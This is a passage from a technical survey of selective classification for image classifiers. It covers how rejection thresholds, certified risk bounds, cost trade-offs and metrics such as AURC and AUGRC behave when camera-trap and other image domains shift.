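The limit applies to each accepted image rather than to their average, which makes the rule strict. Suppose 80% of familiar images have low scores and an error rate of 4%, and the other 20% have high scores and an error rate of 34%. The overall error rate is 10%, so the rule accepts only the images with low scores. At the new site, let the error rate for each kind of image stay the same while the share with low scores drops to 30%. For comparison, assume that the 95% threshold accepts three quarters of the high-scoring images at both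 sites:

| | 95% threshold | Accuracy-based threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on familiar images | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy on accepted familiar images | 91.3% | 96% |
| Coverage at the new site | 82.5% | 30% |
| Accuracy on accepted new-site images | 76.9% | 96% |

Unlike the 95% threshold, the accuracy-based rule tolerates a change in the mix of scores. When more images are doubtful, it answers fewer of them, and its answers stay as accurate as before. But this works only if each score has the same error rate at both sites. In the example with the two groups of margins, the accepted images were 91% accurate on familiar data and 41% accurate at the new site, and no threshold learned from the familiar data could have accounted for that drop. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a shift may produce a completely new relation between score and accuracy, and say only that they hope the old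 one holds.

In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, the accuracy-based threshold with the ViM score mostly recovered the accuracy seen on familiar data, but coverage was low. With maximum logit, coverage was higher, but accuracy often fell short of that level, for example on the camera-trap images. Müller and colleagues infer that the logits alone do not contain enough information for this purpose. They call the approach tentative because accuracy on a few domains dropped well below the target.

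The threshold is also hard to set when the classifier is very accurate. If a classifier gets 99% of familiar images right, the threshold is an error probability of 1%, and 1,000 labelled images contain only about ten errors to help locate that point.

### What knowing the threat is worth

A team that has some idea of what will go wrong, such as fog on the lens, could include examples of it when setting the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much this helps. Their monitors are meant to reject wrong answers, whether or not the input is familiar. The design resembles the one Guérin and colleagues used to test a perfect outlier detector. It has three image collections, two networks for each, and nine threats covering unknown classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Each network was paired with four rejection scores, making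 24 monitors.

For each threat, they set the threshold on four different collections of labelled data:

| Data for setting the threshold | What the team would have to know |
|---|---|
| Familiar images only | Nothing about threats |
| Familiar images and the threat in the test | Exactly what is coming |
| Familiar images and the other eight threats | Some threats, but not the one that is coming |
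| Familiar images and all nine threats | The coming threat, among many others |

The test set always contained separate familiar images together with images of the one threat under study.

Setting a threshold on labelled data also requires a measure of success. They began with the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 trials it led to a threshold that rejected every test input. This can happen when errors are common in the tuning data. If 70% of the answers are wrong, for example, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.82. They therefore also tried F1 after repeating examples of the rarer kind until right and wrong answers were roughly balanced, and the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of right answers accepted. The g-mean is zero when everything is rejected.

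Thresholds were best when the exact threat was known. Adding the other eight threats made them worse, and statistically no better than thresholds set with the coming threat left out. Dang and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the relevant examples were a small part of a varied collection.

When the coming threat was unknown, including other threats helped when optimising the rebalanced F1 but hurt when optimising the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better option for each measure. Optimising the g-mean on familiar images alone gave better g-mean results than optimising the rebalanced F1 on familiar images plus other threats, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. They advise teams that cannot name the threat to use familiar data alone and optimise the g-mean.

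One of their examples suggests why generic threats can be misleading. It mixes images that look very unusual but that the network still classifies correctly with images that look normal but that it misclassifies. Scores for right and wrong answers then overlap more than they will in use, so the best threshold for the mixture doesn't work well for any single threat.

They also tested a common variant of the 95% threshold, which accepts 95% of the right answers in the tuning data. Optimising the g-mean gave better F1 and g-mean results on the test sets, but the 95% variant rejected fewer right answers, so a team with few biologists may still prefer it. A threshold chosen to maximise the g-mean also has an advantage when methods are compared by g-mean. The statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which method does better more consistently, but not by how much.

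Knowing the threat is also of limited practical value because, as Dang and colleagues point out, a team that already has examples of it would normally add them to the training data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. Researchers often fit an outlier detector's internal settings using a separate set of outliers, which may not resemble the ones that turn up later. Mondal and colleagues propose using the classifier's training data alone. This consistently beat their baselines for detectors with many settings and did about as well for detectors with few.

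### Certified thresholds on unshifted data

If new images come from the same source as the old ones, a team can set a limit on selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, and find a threshold that meets the limit with a stated confidence. This requires labelled calibration images that were not used to train the classifier or design the score.

The main tool is a binomial upper bound on the error rate. Suppose a threshold accepts *m* calibration images and *k* of the answers are wrong. The observed error rate *k*/*m* may be low by luck, so the team uses the highest true rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is still at least *δ*. With no errors, this is the rate *r* for which (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup> = *δ*. For 100 accepted images without an error and a *δ* of 5%, the bound is about 3%.

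Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, gives a clear worked case. The classifier was a ResNet-18 network that got 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test images right. One of its five rejection scores was entropy, an output-based score that is high when the network spreads its probabilities over several classes. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label. Gogulapati took up to 21 for each score from a separate set of 1,000 images.
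2. For each candidate, count the accepted calibration images and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper bound on the error rate.
4. Keep the candidates with a bound no higher than the limit, and choose the one that accepts the most images.

Testing more candidate rules makes a lucky result more likely, so each bound has to be more conservative. Gogulapati allowed for five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, or 315 rules, and divided the 5% risk of a false certificate among them, which gave each bound a *δ* of about 0.016%.

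With a 5% limit on the error rate and 1,000 calibration images, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 images, 15 of which were misclassified. The observed error rate was 1.8%, and the upper bound was 4.03%, so the rule met the limit. Without the allowance for 315 rules, the bound would have been about 2.7%. On 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 84.82%, and 2.05% of those were misclassified.

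Smaller calibration sets gave lower coverage because their bounds are wider. Entropy accepted 80.56% of test images after calibration on 500 images and 70.84% after calibration on 250. For a simple feature-based score, the distance to the average features of the predicted class, no threshold passed with either of these smaller sets, and coverage reached only 61.96% with 1,000 calibration images. These figures come from one dataset and one training run, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a ranking of the scores.

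*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a procedure that does not divide *δ*. It starts from the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops before the first one whose bound is above the limit. The procedure can choose a threshold that breaks the limit only if it accepts the first such threshold on its path, and the chance of that is at most *δ*.

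Without the bound, the loosest threshold with an observed error rate within the limit can exceed that limit on new data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this way of choosing a threshold on simulated data with 200 calibration points and no shift. At a limit of 5%, the error rate on test data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. With certified thresholds, the error rate never exceeded the limit in those simulations, but the thresholds often accepted nothing. With 200 points and a *δ* of 10% divided among 200 candidate thresholds, a binomial certificate for a 5% limit requires at least 149 accepted points, even if none of them is an error.

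### Why the certificate lapses after a shift

A binomial certificate accounts for chance in drawing the calibration images, but it assumes that calibration and future images are independent draws from the same population. At a new camera site, the error rate among accepted images is a different quantity from the one the calibration data estimate. More calibration images from the old cameras make the estimate of the old rate more precise but don't bring it closer to the new rate. *ShiftGuard* has the same limitation. Gogulapati ran no tests on shifted data and states that the guarantee does not extend to such data.

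Zhou and Wang measured the damage by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. The data came from six groups with different error rates and score distributions. In the random split, all six groups contributed to both calibration and test data. In the grouped split, three groups supplied the calibration data and the other three the test data. With a limit of 10% on the error rate and a permitted failure rate of 10%, they obtained these results for the binomial bound:

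| | Trials that exceeded the limit | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0% | 64% |
| Grouped split | 27% | 62% |
| Grouped split, strictest group threshold | 1% | 2% |

Coverage barely changed between the random and grouped splits, so a team monitoring only coverage would have had no warning. In the last row, Zhou and Wang certified a threshold for each calibration group separately and used the strictest. This method brought the failures back under 10% but left almost nothing answered, and it offers no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration data.

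The failures on real data depended on which groups were new. In one test, the system had to detect AI-generated images from three generators missing from the calibration data. No run exceeded the 20% limit when the test data included at most one of the three hardest generators, but every run exceeded it when the data included all three. Likewise, a certificate for ten cameras describes an average over those ten and gives little information about an eleventh that resembles the worst of them.

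The procedure in *Certify or Refuse*, described earlier with coverage floors, extends certificates to covariate shift, but it requires unlabelled data from the new source and strong assumptions about the shift. Rabanser recommends combining rejection with a more robust ranking or with a separate check for shift. A team can use such a check to detect that its certificate no longer applies, but not to measure the classifier's new accuracy.

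Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, instead use labelled data from the new conditions to test a certified threshold. Their system detects cars from laser scans of the road, and the threshold limits the average share of wrong detections among those it accepts in each scan. They transferred thresholds from near to far distances, from clear weather to rain, and between two driving datasets in both directions. Each test could show that the limit holds, show that it fails, or be inconclusive.

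When every scan was treated as an independent observation, some thresholds failed to meet the error limit after a move to far distances, to rain or to the other dataset. Those that met it rejected most of the correct detections. In rain, the AUROC for separating right from wrong detections had not decreased, so a score can rank answers as well as before while its old threshold accepts too many errors.

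However, successive scans from one drive show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither dataset was large enough to show that any limit held, and no transfer clearly failed. Camera-trap teams have the same problem, because one passing animal can trigger a burst of almost identical images.

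## Weighing gains against coverage

At their 95% thresholds, Rule F keeps 400 of the 1,000 new-site images, on which the classifier is 85% accurate, and Rule S keeps 850, on which it is 64.9% accurate. The team can also reject nothing and get 60% accuracy on all 1,000. The best option depends on how harmful a wrong answer and a withheld answer are to the team.

### When one rule is better at any price

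One option dominates another if its accuracy on accepted images and its coverage are both at least as high, and at least one is higher. None of the three options dominates another, because the more accurate an option is, the fewer images it accepts. The same holds if OOD-Gain or ID-Gain replaces accuracy, since both rank the options in the same order as accuracy does.

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, count answers instead. They assume that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs something between 0 and 1. One rule then beats another, whatever the exact cost of a rejection, in three cases:

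- Both reject the same number of images, but one gives more right answers.
- Both give the same number of right answers, but one rejects more images.
- Both give the same number of wrong answers, but one rejects fewer images.

More generally, if one rule gives at least as many right answers as another and no more wrong ones, it is at least as good however heavily errors are penalized. Suppose a third rule answers 440 images and gets 340 right. Rule F gives as many right answers and 40 fewer wrong ones, so it is better, but it does not dominate the third rule because its coverage is lower. A dominating rule can give more wrong answers in total because it answers more images. This matters only if errors are penalized so heavily that the team would do better to answer nothing.

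Rule F gives 238 fewer wrong answers than Rule S but also 212 fewer right ones, so the team cannot choose between them without deciding how many right answers it would give up to avoid one wrong answer.

### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −*k*:

| Option | Right | Wrong | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 600 − 400*k* |
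| Rule S | 552 | 298 | 552 − 298*k* |
| Rule F | 340 | 60 | 340 − 60*k* |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering everything is best if *k* is below 48/102 (about 0.47). Rule S is best from there to 212/238 (about 0.89), and Rule F is best from there to 340/60 (about 5.67). If *k* is higher still, leaving every image to the biologist is best. Rule S is best only in a narrow range, where a wrong answer does somewhat less harm than a right answer does good.

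Condessa and colleagues also propose a measure, classification quality, which is the share of images on which the system either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. It is 68% for Rule F, 65.4% for Rule S and 60% for answering everything. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) uses it because accuracy and the rejected share do not directly rank rules that reject different amounts. For a fixed classifier, classification quality always ranks rules in the same order as the total value at *k* = 1. It is a sensible measure only if withholding a right answer is as bad as failing to withhold a wrong one.

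Chow's rule applies the same payoffs to a single image. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the general form, in which the threshold depends on the loss from rejecting minus the loss from a right answer, divided by the loss from an error minus the loss from a right answer. With the payoffs above, this ratio is 1/(1 + *k*), the *t* in Chow's rule.

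The same calculation, applied to groups of images, gives the boundaries between the options. The classifier would correctly classify 32% of the images that Rule S rejects, so one boundary is at *k* = 0.47, where *k*/(1 + *k*) equals 32%. It correctly classifies 85% of the images that Rule F accepts, so the other is at *k* = 5.67, where *k*/(1 + *k*) equals 85%.

Chow's rule only requires a rejection score that puts each image on the correct side of the threshold, so the probabilities don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the classifier should answer above a probability of 0.8, it makes no difference whether an image has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96.

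### The price of a withheld answer

If reviewing an image costs *h* in a biologist's time, each withheld answer is worth −*h* instead of 0. Every boundary then moves up, so errors have to be more costly before rejection is worthwhile:

| Review cost *h* | Rule S beats answering everything above | Rule F beats Rule S above | Answering nothing beats Rule F above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *k* = 0.47 | *k* = 0.89 | *k* = 5.67 |
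| 0.2 | *k* = 0.76 | *k* = 1.27 | *k* = 7 |
| 0.5 | *k* = 1.21 | *k* = 1.84 | *k* = 9 |

For a single image, the probability required for an answer falls from *k*/(1 + *k*) to (*k* − *h*)/(1 + *k*).

This table includes the biologist's time but not the value of the resulting label. If that label is worth as much as a right answer from the classifier, and the biologist's time subtracts 0.2, a withheld answer has a net value of 0.8. Rule F is then best for any *k* below a third, and above that it is best to have the biologist label everything. The team therefore has to decide whether a withheld image is lost or will get a label later, since this can matter more than the exact penalty for an error.

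Some images also take longer to review than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input. Suppose the cost is 1 for an error, 0.1 for reviewing a clear daylight image, and 0.3 for reviewing a blurred night image. The classifier should then answer when the probability of its predicted class is above 0.9 for the daylight image and above 0.7 for the night image.

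A team may know how many inputs it can review but not what each review costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this situation, in which the limit is how fast people can process the rejected inputs. If the biologist has time to review only 200 of the 1,000 images, she cannot use Rule F, however serious errors are.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the same kind of rule is optimal whether the problem sets a penalty for rejections, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. The rule accepts inputs with an expected loss below a threshold and rejects those above it. Where many inputs lie exactly at the threshold, it may accept a random share of them. Only the threshold differs between the three versions of the problem, so with an ideal score, the team could rank the images first and choose the threshold later.

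### Comparing scores at the same coverage

Rules F and S differ in how they order the images and in how many they accept. To compare only the ordering, the team can tighten Rule S until it also accepts 400 images. Suppose the classifier gets 344 of these right. Rule S's accuracy is then 86%, against 85% for Rule F, and its total value of 344 − 56*k* is higher than Rule F's at any *k*. A lead of four right answers could easily be chance. But Rule S was 20 points less accurate at the 95% thresholds because it accepted more images, not because its score was worse.

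To find out which of two rules is more accurate at equal coverage, the team only needs to label the images that one rule accepts and the other rejects. If each rule accepts 400 images and 300 of those are the same, the team needs to label the other 100 from each.

The team needs these labels because it cannot tell from the scores alone which one is better. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *One Score, Two Decisions* with two independent confidence scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The classifier could be right exactly when the first score is above 0.5, or exactly when the second is. The scores' distribution and the overall accuracy are the same in both cases, but the better score is different.

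Jiang and colleagues include a comparison at equal coverage. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool, ranks genes that might explain a patient's symptoms, and its first choice was right in 13.3% of cases of ultra-rare disease. When they accepted only the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the first and second choices, accuracy was 29.0%. Selecting cases by the first choice's own score was not reliable.

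Müller and colleagues found a real case like Rules F and S. They plotted accuracy against coverage for ViM, maximum logit and a Gaussian mixture, averaged over their classifiers. ViM and maximum logit had similar curves on the camera-trap images, and maximum logit was slightly ahead on PACS. The Gaussian mixture was clearly worse. On the camera-trap images at the 95% threshold, however, ViM had a median OOD-Gain of 28 points at 41% coverage, while maximum logit had 5 points at 85% coverage. Much of ViM's advantage in accuracy therefore came from accepting fewer images.

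ViM's advantage still holds for a team with no images from the new site, because the threshold the team sets on familiar data happens to give ViM higher accuracy than the maximum logit rule. Once the team has unlabelled images from the site, it could tighten the maximum logit rule to match ViM's coverage and expect similar accuracy.

### Averaging over all thresholds

Researchers who compare many scores often want one number for the whole curve, and they usually choose the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all coverages. To compute it, they sort the images from most to least confident, calculate the error rate on the first image, the first two, the first three and so on, and average these rates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as the expected error rate among accepted inputs when the coverage is chosen at random.

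Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is suitable for judging one threshold but not for averaging over many. Selective risk is calculated only from accepted inputs, so a single confident error has a very large effect at low coverage, when few other answers are accepted. They propose averaging generalized risk instead, which is the share of all inputs that are accepted and answered wrongly. When all errors are equally bad, generalized risk is the same as residual hazard (6% for Rule F and 29.8% for Rule S). Its average over all coverages is the area under the generalized-risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Lower is better for both averages.

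A small example shows the difference. Three classifiers each answer ten images, ranked from most confident (1) to least confident (10):

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1, 10 | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.165 |

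A and B are equally accurate and equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but A's AURC is twice B's because A's most confident answer is wrong. C is less accurate than A and ranks its answers worse, yet its AURC is better than A's. A and B have the same AUGRC, and C's is worse.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive an error's weight in AURC as −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of inputs with lower confidence. This weight is 0.69 in the middle of the confidence ranking and 4.6 at the edge of the top 1%, and it grows without limit towards the top. In AUGRC, the weight is *G*. With 1,000 images, moving one error from first place to tenth cuts its contribution to AURC by 38%, but its contribution to AUGRC by only about 1%.

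Traub and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, where one system was more accurate than another and ranked its errors better but had a worse AURC. Only four of its 446 errors were among roughly the most confident 27% of its answers, but those four had a large effect on the result. Both systems' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

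They then ranked 13 scores on six datasets, using a benchmark whose makers had recommended AURC. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On shifted camera-trap images from iWildCam, maximum softmax probability rose from sixth place to second. An entropy score from a network trained with DeepGamblers, a method that lets the network abstain, fell from fourth to tenth. Some of the new ranks mean little because the five best AUGRC values on these images were all between 0.054 and 0.056.

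AURC's sensitivity to a few doubtful labels is a good practical reason to prefer AUGRC. The argument from principle is weaker, because Traub and colleagues require a measure to judge rankings as AUROC does, which rules out any measure that gives confident errors extra weight. A team that plans to accept only its model's most confident answers has reason to give those errors extra weight, although it would do better to measure accuracy at the coverage it plans to use.

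### What AUGRC is made of

Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on accuracy, *A*, and the AUROC for errors, which is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher rejection score than a random right one. This is because AUGRC is the probability that a random image is both accepted and misclassified when the threshold is the score of another random image.

1. The classifier gets the second image wrong with probability 1 − *A*.
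2. If the classifier gets the threshold image right, which has probability *A*, the rule accepts the misclassified image with probability 1 − AUROC.
3. If it gets the threshold image wrong too, the rule accepts the second image half the time.

Putting these together gives

AUGRC = *A*(1 − *A*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *A*)²

For a classifier with 60% accuracy and a score with an AUROC of 0.75, this is 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.14, so an average of 14% of images get a wrong answer across all thresholds. Random rejection would give 0.20, and a perfect ranking would give 0.08.

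For a fixed classifier, AUGRC and AUROC for errors rank scores in the same order. When AUGRC is used to compare different classifiers, accuracy can outweigh the quality of the ranking. If the team replaced its classifier with one that is 85% accurate and rejected images at random, AUGRC would be 0.075, slightly better than the old classifier with a perfect ranking. Yet with that ranking, the old classifier could answer 60% of the images without an error, while the new one would get 15% of its answers wrong at any coverage.

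Subtracting the best possible value removes the second term of the formula, and dividing by *A*(1 − *A*) then leaves a measure that depends only on ranking. Ranking and accuracy are harder to separate in AURC. The average gap that Rabanser and Papernot report is AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at the same accuracy. This gap still depends on accuracy, as the earlier calculation for random rejection showed.

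### What an average leaves out

Two curves can cross, and then the score with the better average may be worse at the coverage a team needs. Suppose the team also loosens Rule F until it accepts 850 images and finds that the classifier gets 570 of them right:

| | Score of Rule F | Score of Rule S |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 400 accepted images | 85% | 86% |
| Accuracy on 850 accepted images | 67.1% | 64.9% |
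| AURC | 0.233 | 0.235 |
| AUGRC | 0.140 | 0.143 |

The areas are calculated as if errors were evenly spread between the measured points. Rule F's score is better on both averages, but Rule S's is the better choice for a team that wants 40% coverage.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a real case in which a score did better at coverages of 50% to 70% but worse at 80%, where it missed more critical cases. Its area under the curve was still favourable. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the curve if some coverages are of no interest.

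An average over thresholds also does not show whether a threshold chosen on familiar data will work at a new site. AURC and AUGRC use the rejection scores only to rank the test images. If every score at the new site rose by the same amount, neither measure would change, but a fixed threshold might reject every image.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, ran into both problems. Their system suggests a biopsy, suggests none, or leaves the image to a radiologist. They compared three rejection scores, each with a threshold meant to accept 80% of familiar images:

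| | Disagreement between five networks (mutual information) | Variance between the networks | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| AUGRC | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Images left to a radiologist | 31.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| Malignant images with no biopsy suggested | 0.39% | 0.22% | 0.14% |

Maximum softmax probability was best on both averages and missed the fewest cancers, but it left the most images to radiologists. The differences in workload are small enough to be due to chance.

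Sadib and colleagues applied their previously chosen disagreement score, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection. A threshold meant to accept 50% of images accepted 20.5%. With the threshold meant to accept 80%, the share of images left to radiologists rose from 31.1% to 63.0%. This share includes images that passed the threshold but had an intermediate probability of cancer. Only 62.4% of biopsy suggestions were for malignant nodules, against a target of 95%, though malignant nodules were also less common in the new collection.

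Without a shift, a better ranking can lead directly to a better rule. In Gogulapati's certified test, entropy alone had a higher AUROC for errors than a combination of softmax probability, entropy and feature distance (0.923 against 0.881), and it also accepted more images under the same 5% limit (84.8% against 80.6%).

Comparing averages also takes many labels. When two classifiers give the same answer for an image, its label cannot affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because they may rank the image differently. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, made 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labelling only the images on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to determine which was more accurate, but never which had the lower AUGRC. Choosing between confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers took 68% to 91% of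 10,000 labels, or 50% to 67% if a slightly higher AUGRC was acceptable. A team at a new site may therefore have to label most of its test images to choose a score by AUGRC, whereas comparing two rules at fixed thresholds only requires labels for the images that one rule accepts and the other rejects.

### Choosing the measure for the decision

If the team has to use Rule F or Rule S as it stands, it needs the two gains and the coverage at the 95% thresholds, because those describe the answers it will get. These figures are poor evidence for choosing a score to develop further, since a score can look weak only because its threshold is loose. The accuracy-coverage curve is more useful for that choice, and AUGRC is a reasonable summary of it if the team has not yet chosen a coverage.

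Choosing a point on the curve requires specifying costs. If review is free, then among the example's four combinations of score and coverage, answering everything is best for *k* below 0.25. Rule F's score at 85% coverage is best for *k* between 0.25 and about 1.01, and Rule S's score at 40% coverage is best from there up to about 6.1. Neither of the original rules is best for any value of *k*, because the 95% threshold put each score at the coverage where the other score does better.

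## How the three quantities vary across image domains

When Müller and colleagues applied the 95% threshold to 32 new domains, median coverage with Deep-KNN alone ranged from 5% to 98% across domains, and median OOD-Gain ranged from 0 to 42 points. Much of this variation comes from how much harder a domain's images are for the classifier and whether they score as unfamiliar.

### The experiment

The domains come from six image collections:

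| Collection | Images | Domains left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Animals, objects and people | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | Everyday photographs | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 |
| OfficeHome | Everyday objects | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos |
| TerraIncognita | Camera-trap images | Camera locations 38, 43, 46 and 100 |
| DomainNet | Many kinds of object | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches |
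| SVIRO | Computer-generated car interiors | Ten car models |

For each left-out domain, Müller and colleagues trained nine classifiers on the other domains of the same collection. Three used ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training images (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). These were a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer. The other six used methods designed to help a classifier cope with new domains: Fish, GroupDRO, SD, SagNet, Mixup and VREx. For example, GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever training domain currently has the highest loss, and VREx penalises differences in loss between the training domains.

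This made 288 networks. Training lasted up to 100 passes through the data on the four smaller collections and up to 10 on DomainNet and SVIRO. Müller and colleagues kept the version of each network that was most accurate on familiar validation images and computed nine rejection scores on it, which gives the 2,592 combinations. They tuned the scores very little. For Deep-KNN, they set *k* to 1 after a check on familiar PACS images, so the score is the distance to the nearest training image.

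The study appeared in June 2023, and its network designs and robust training methods date from 2016 to 2021. Larger models trained on more varied images might have smaller shift gaps and different features, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

No later study seems to have repeated the experiment or reported the same three quantities together. Müller's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and Domain Generalization*, reprints the results and adds that coverage on familiar test images was very similar to coverage on the validation images. A badly set threshold is therefore unlikely to explain low coverage on a new domain. Liang and colleagues cite the study as showing that existing outlier scores are not good enough for rejecting errors under shift. The study's own conclusion was less harsh. It found that the scores raise accuracy significantly but do not offer a good trade-off in every domain.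 Liang and colleagues evaluated their own scores with risk-coverage curves, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the figures at the 95% threshold.

### Results by collection

Müller and colleagues give the median over classifiers for each left-out domain. Each cell in the table below shows those medians averaged over the domains in a collection, in the order OOD-Gain, ID-Gain, coverage.

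| | Deep-KNN | ViM | Maximum softmax probability | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +10, −1, 71% | +8, −3, 70% | +7, −5, 83% | +3, −8, 73% |
| VLCS | +2, −9, 87% | +2, −9, 85% | +2, −9, 93% | 0, −10, 87% |
| OfficeHome | +9, −16, 81% | +7, −18, 81% | +8, −16, 83% | 0, −25, 92% |
| TerraIncognita | +32, −9, 34% | +30, −12, 36% | +4, −38, 84% | +9, −31, 45% |
| DomainNet | +4, −15, 84% | +2, −17, 90% | +3, −17, 92% | −1, −21, 92% |
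| SVIRO | +10, 0, 29% | +9, 0, 21% | +7, 0, 59% | +6, 0, 22% |

Their own summary instead takes one median over all domains and classifiers in a collection, which gives similar figures. On TerraIncognita, Deep-KNN has an OOD-Gain of 32 points, an ID-Gain of −8 and a coverage of 37%, while maximum softmax probability has 4, −38 and 85%. On PACS, Deep-KNN has 11, 0 and 66%, and maximum softmax probability has 7, −4 and 84%.

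The large advantage of feature-based scores comes mostly from camera-trap images. On OfficeHome, maximum softmax probability had nearly the same gains as Deep-KNN at slightly higher coverage, and on VLCS it had the same gains at higher coverage. Deep-KNN is far better on one collection and about equal on several others, so an average over all six could wrongly suggest that it is moderately better everywhere.

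Even on TerraIncognita, the scores differ less in quality than the raw gains suggest. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), a paper on robust training, reports an average accuracy of 51.2% there for ordinary training. At that accuracy, maximum softmax probability, with 84% coverage, could gain at most about 10 points, and it achieved a little over 40% of that. Deep-KNN, with 34% coverage, could gain at most about 49 points, and it achieved about two thirds of that.

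Three of the remaining five scores gave almost the same results, which usually resembled those of maximum softmax probability: maximum logit, energy (which combines all the logits), and a variant of energy that first clips unusually large features. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, behaved much like the Gaussian mixture. Reconstruction error was the weakest, with a median OOD-Gain of 0 or 1 point at three of the four camera locations.

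### Domains with little to gain

When PACS photos were the new domain, Deep-KNN had an OOD-Gain of 2 points, an ID-Gain of 3 points and a coverage of 94%. For maximum softmax probability, the figures were 1 point, 3 points and 97%. The appendix labels this column "Painting", but PACS has no such domain, and art, cartoons and sketches each have their own column, which leaves photos. The figures also fit photos, since *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) reports that ordinary training reached 94.1% accuracy on PACS photos, compared with 73% to 78% on the other three domains.

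Because the ID-Gain is larger than the OOD-Gain, the classifiers must have been more accurate on the photos than on familiar images before rejection. At 94.1% accuracy, a perfect outlier score could add at most 5.9 points. The better scores did little harm here because they rejected only 3% to 9% of the images. The Gaussian mixture rejected 17% and gained 1 point.

DomainNet's photos gave a similar result, with a gain of 3 points at 92% coverage for Deep-KNN. Photos may be easy because Müller and colleagues trained with the DomainBed toolkit, which normally starts from networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. In such cases a small OOD-Gain is a good sign, because the classifier already performs well without the rule.

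### Large shifts that feature-based scores detect

Accuracy fell much further at the camera locations, and the feature-based scores rejected most of the new images. As before, the cells show OOD-Gain, ID-Gain and coverage:

| New location | Deep-KNN | ViM | Maximum softmax probability | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | +30, −16, 45% | +23, −19, 51% | +6, −43, 83% | +7, −37, 70% |
| 43 | +23, −11, 44% | +17, −16, 47% | +3, −28, 91% | +5, −28, 62% |
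| 46 | +42, −8, 14% | +45, −7, 13% | +4, −48, 78% | +13, −34, 14% |
| 100 | +34, +1, 31% | +34, −6, 32% | +4, −31, 84% | +10, −25, 33% |

Subtracting ID-Gain from OOD-Gain gives a shift gap of about 50 points at location 46. As derived earlier, a rule can keep familiar accuracy only if its coverage is at most *A*<sub>OOD</sub>/*A*<sub>ID</sub>, which equals 1 − (shift gap/*A*<sub>ID</sub>). Since *A*<sub>ID</sub> cannot exceed 100%, coverage can be at most 1 minus the shift gap, or about 50% here. Deep-KNN and ViM had coverage well below this limit and came close to familiar accuracy. Maximum softmax probability accepted 78% of the images, so it could not have come close to familiar accuracy however it ranked them.

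The Gaussian mixture and Deep-KNN had almost the same coverage at locations 46 and 100. At location 46, both scores rejected about 86% of the images, but accuracy rose 42 points with Deep-KNN and 13 with the Gaussian mixture, a gap that differences in coverage cannot explain. Both scores detected that the images were unusual, but the model was much less likely to be right about the few images that the Gaussian mixture accepted than about those that Deep-KNN accepted.

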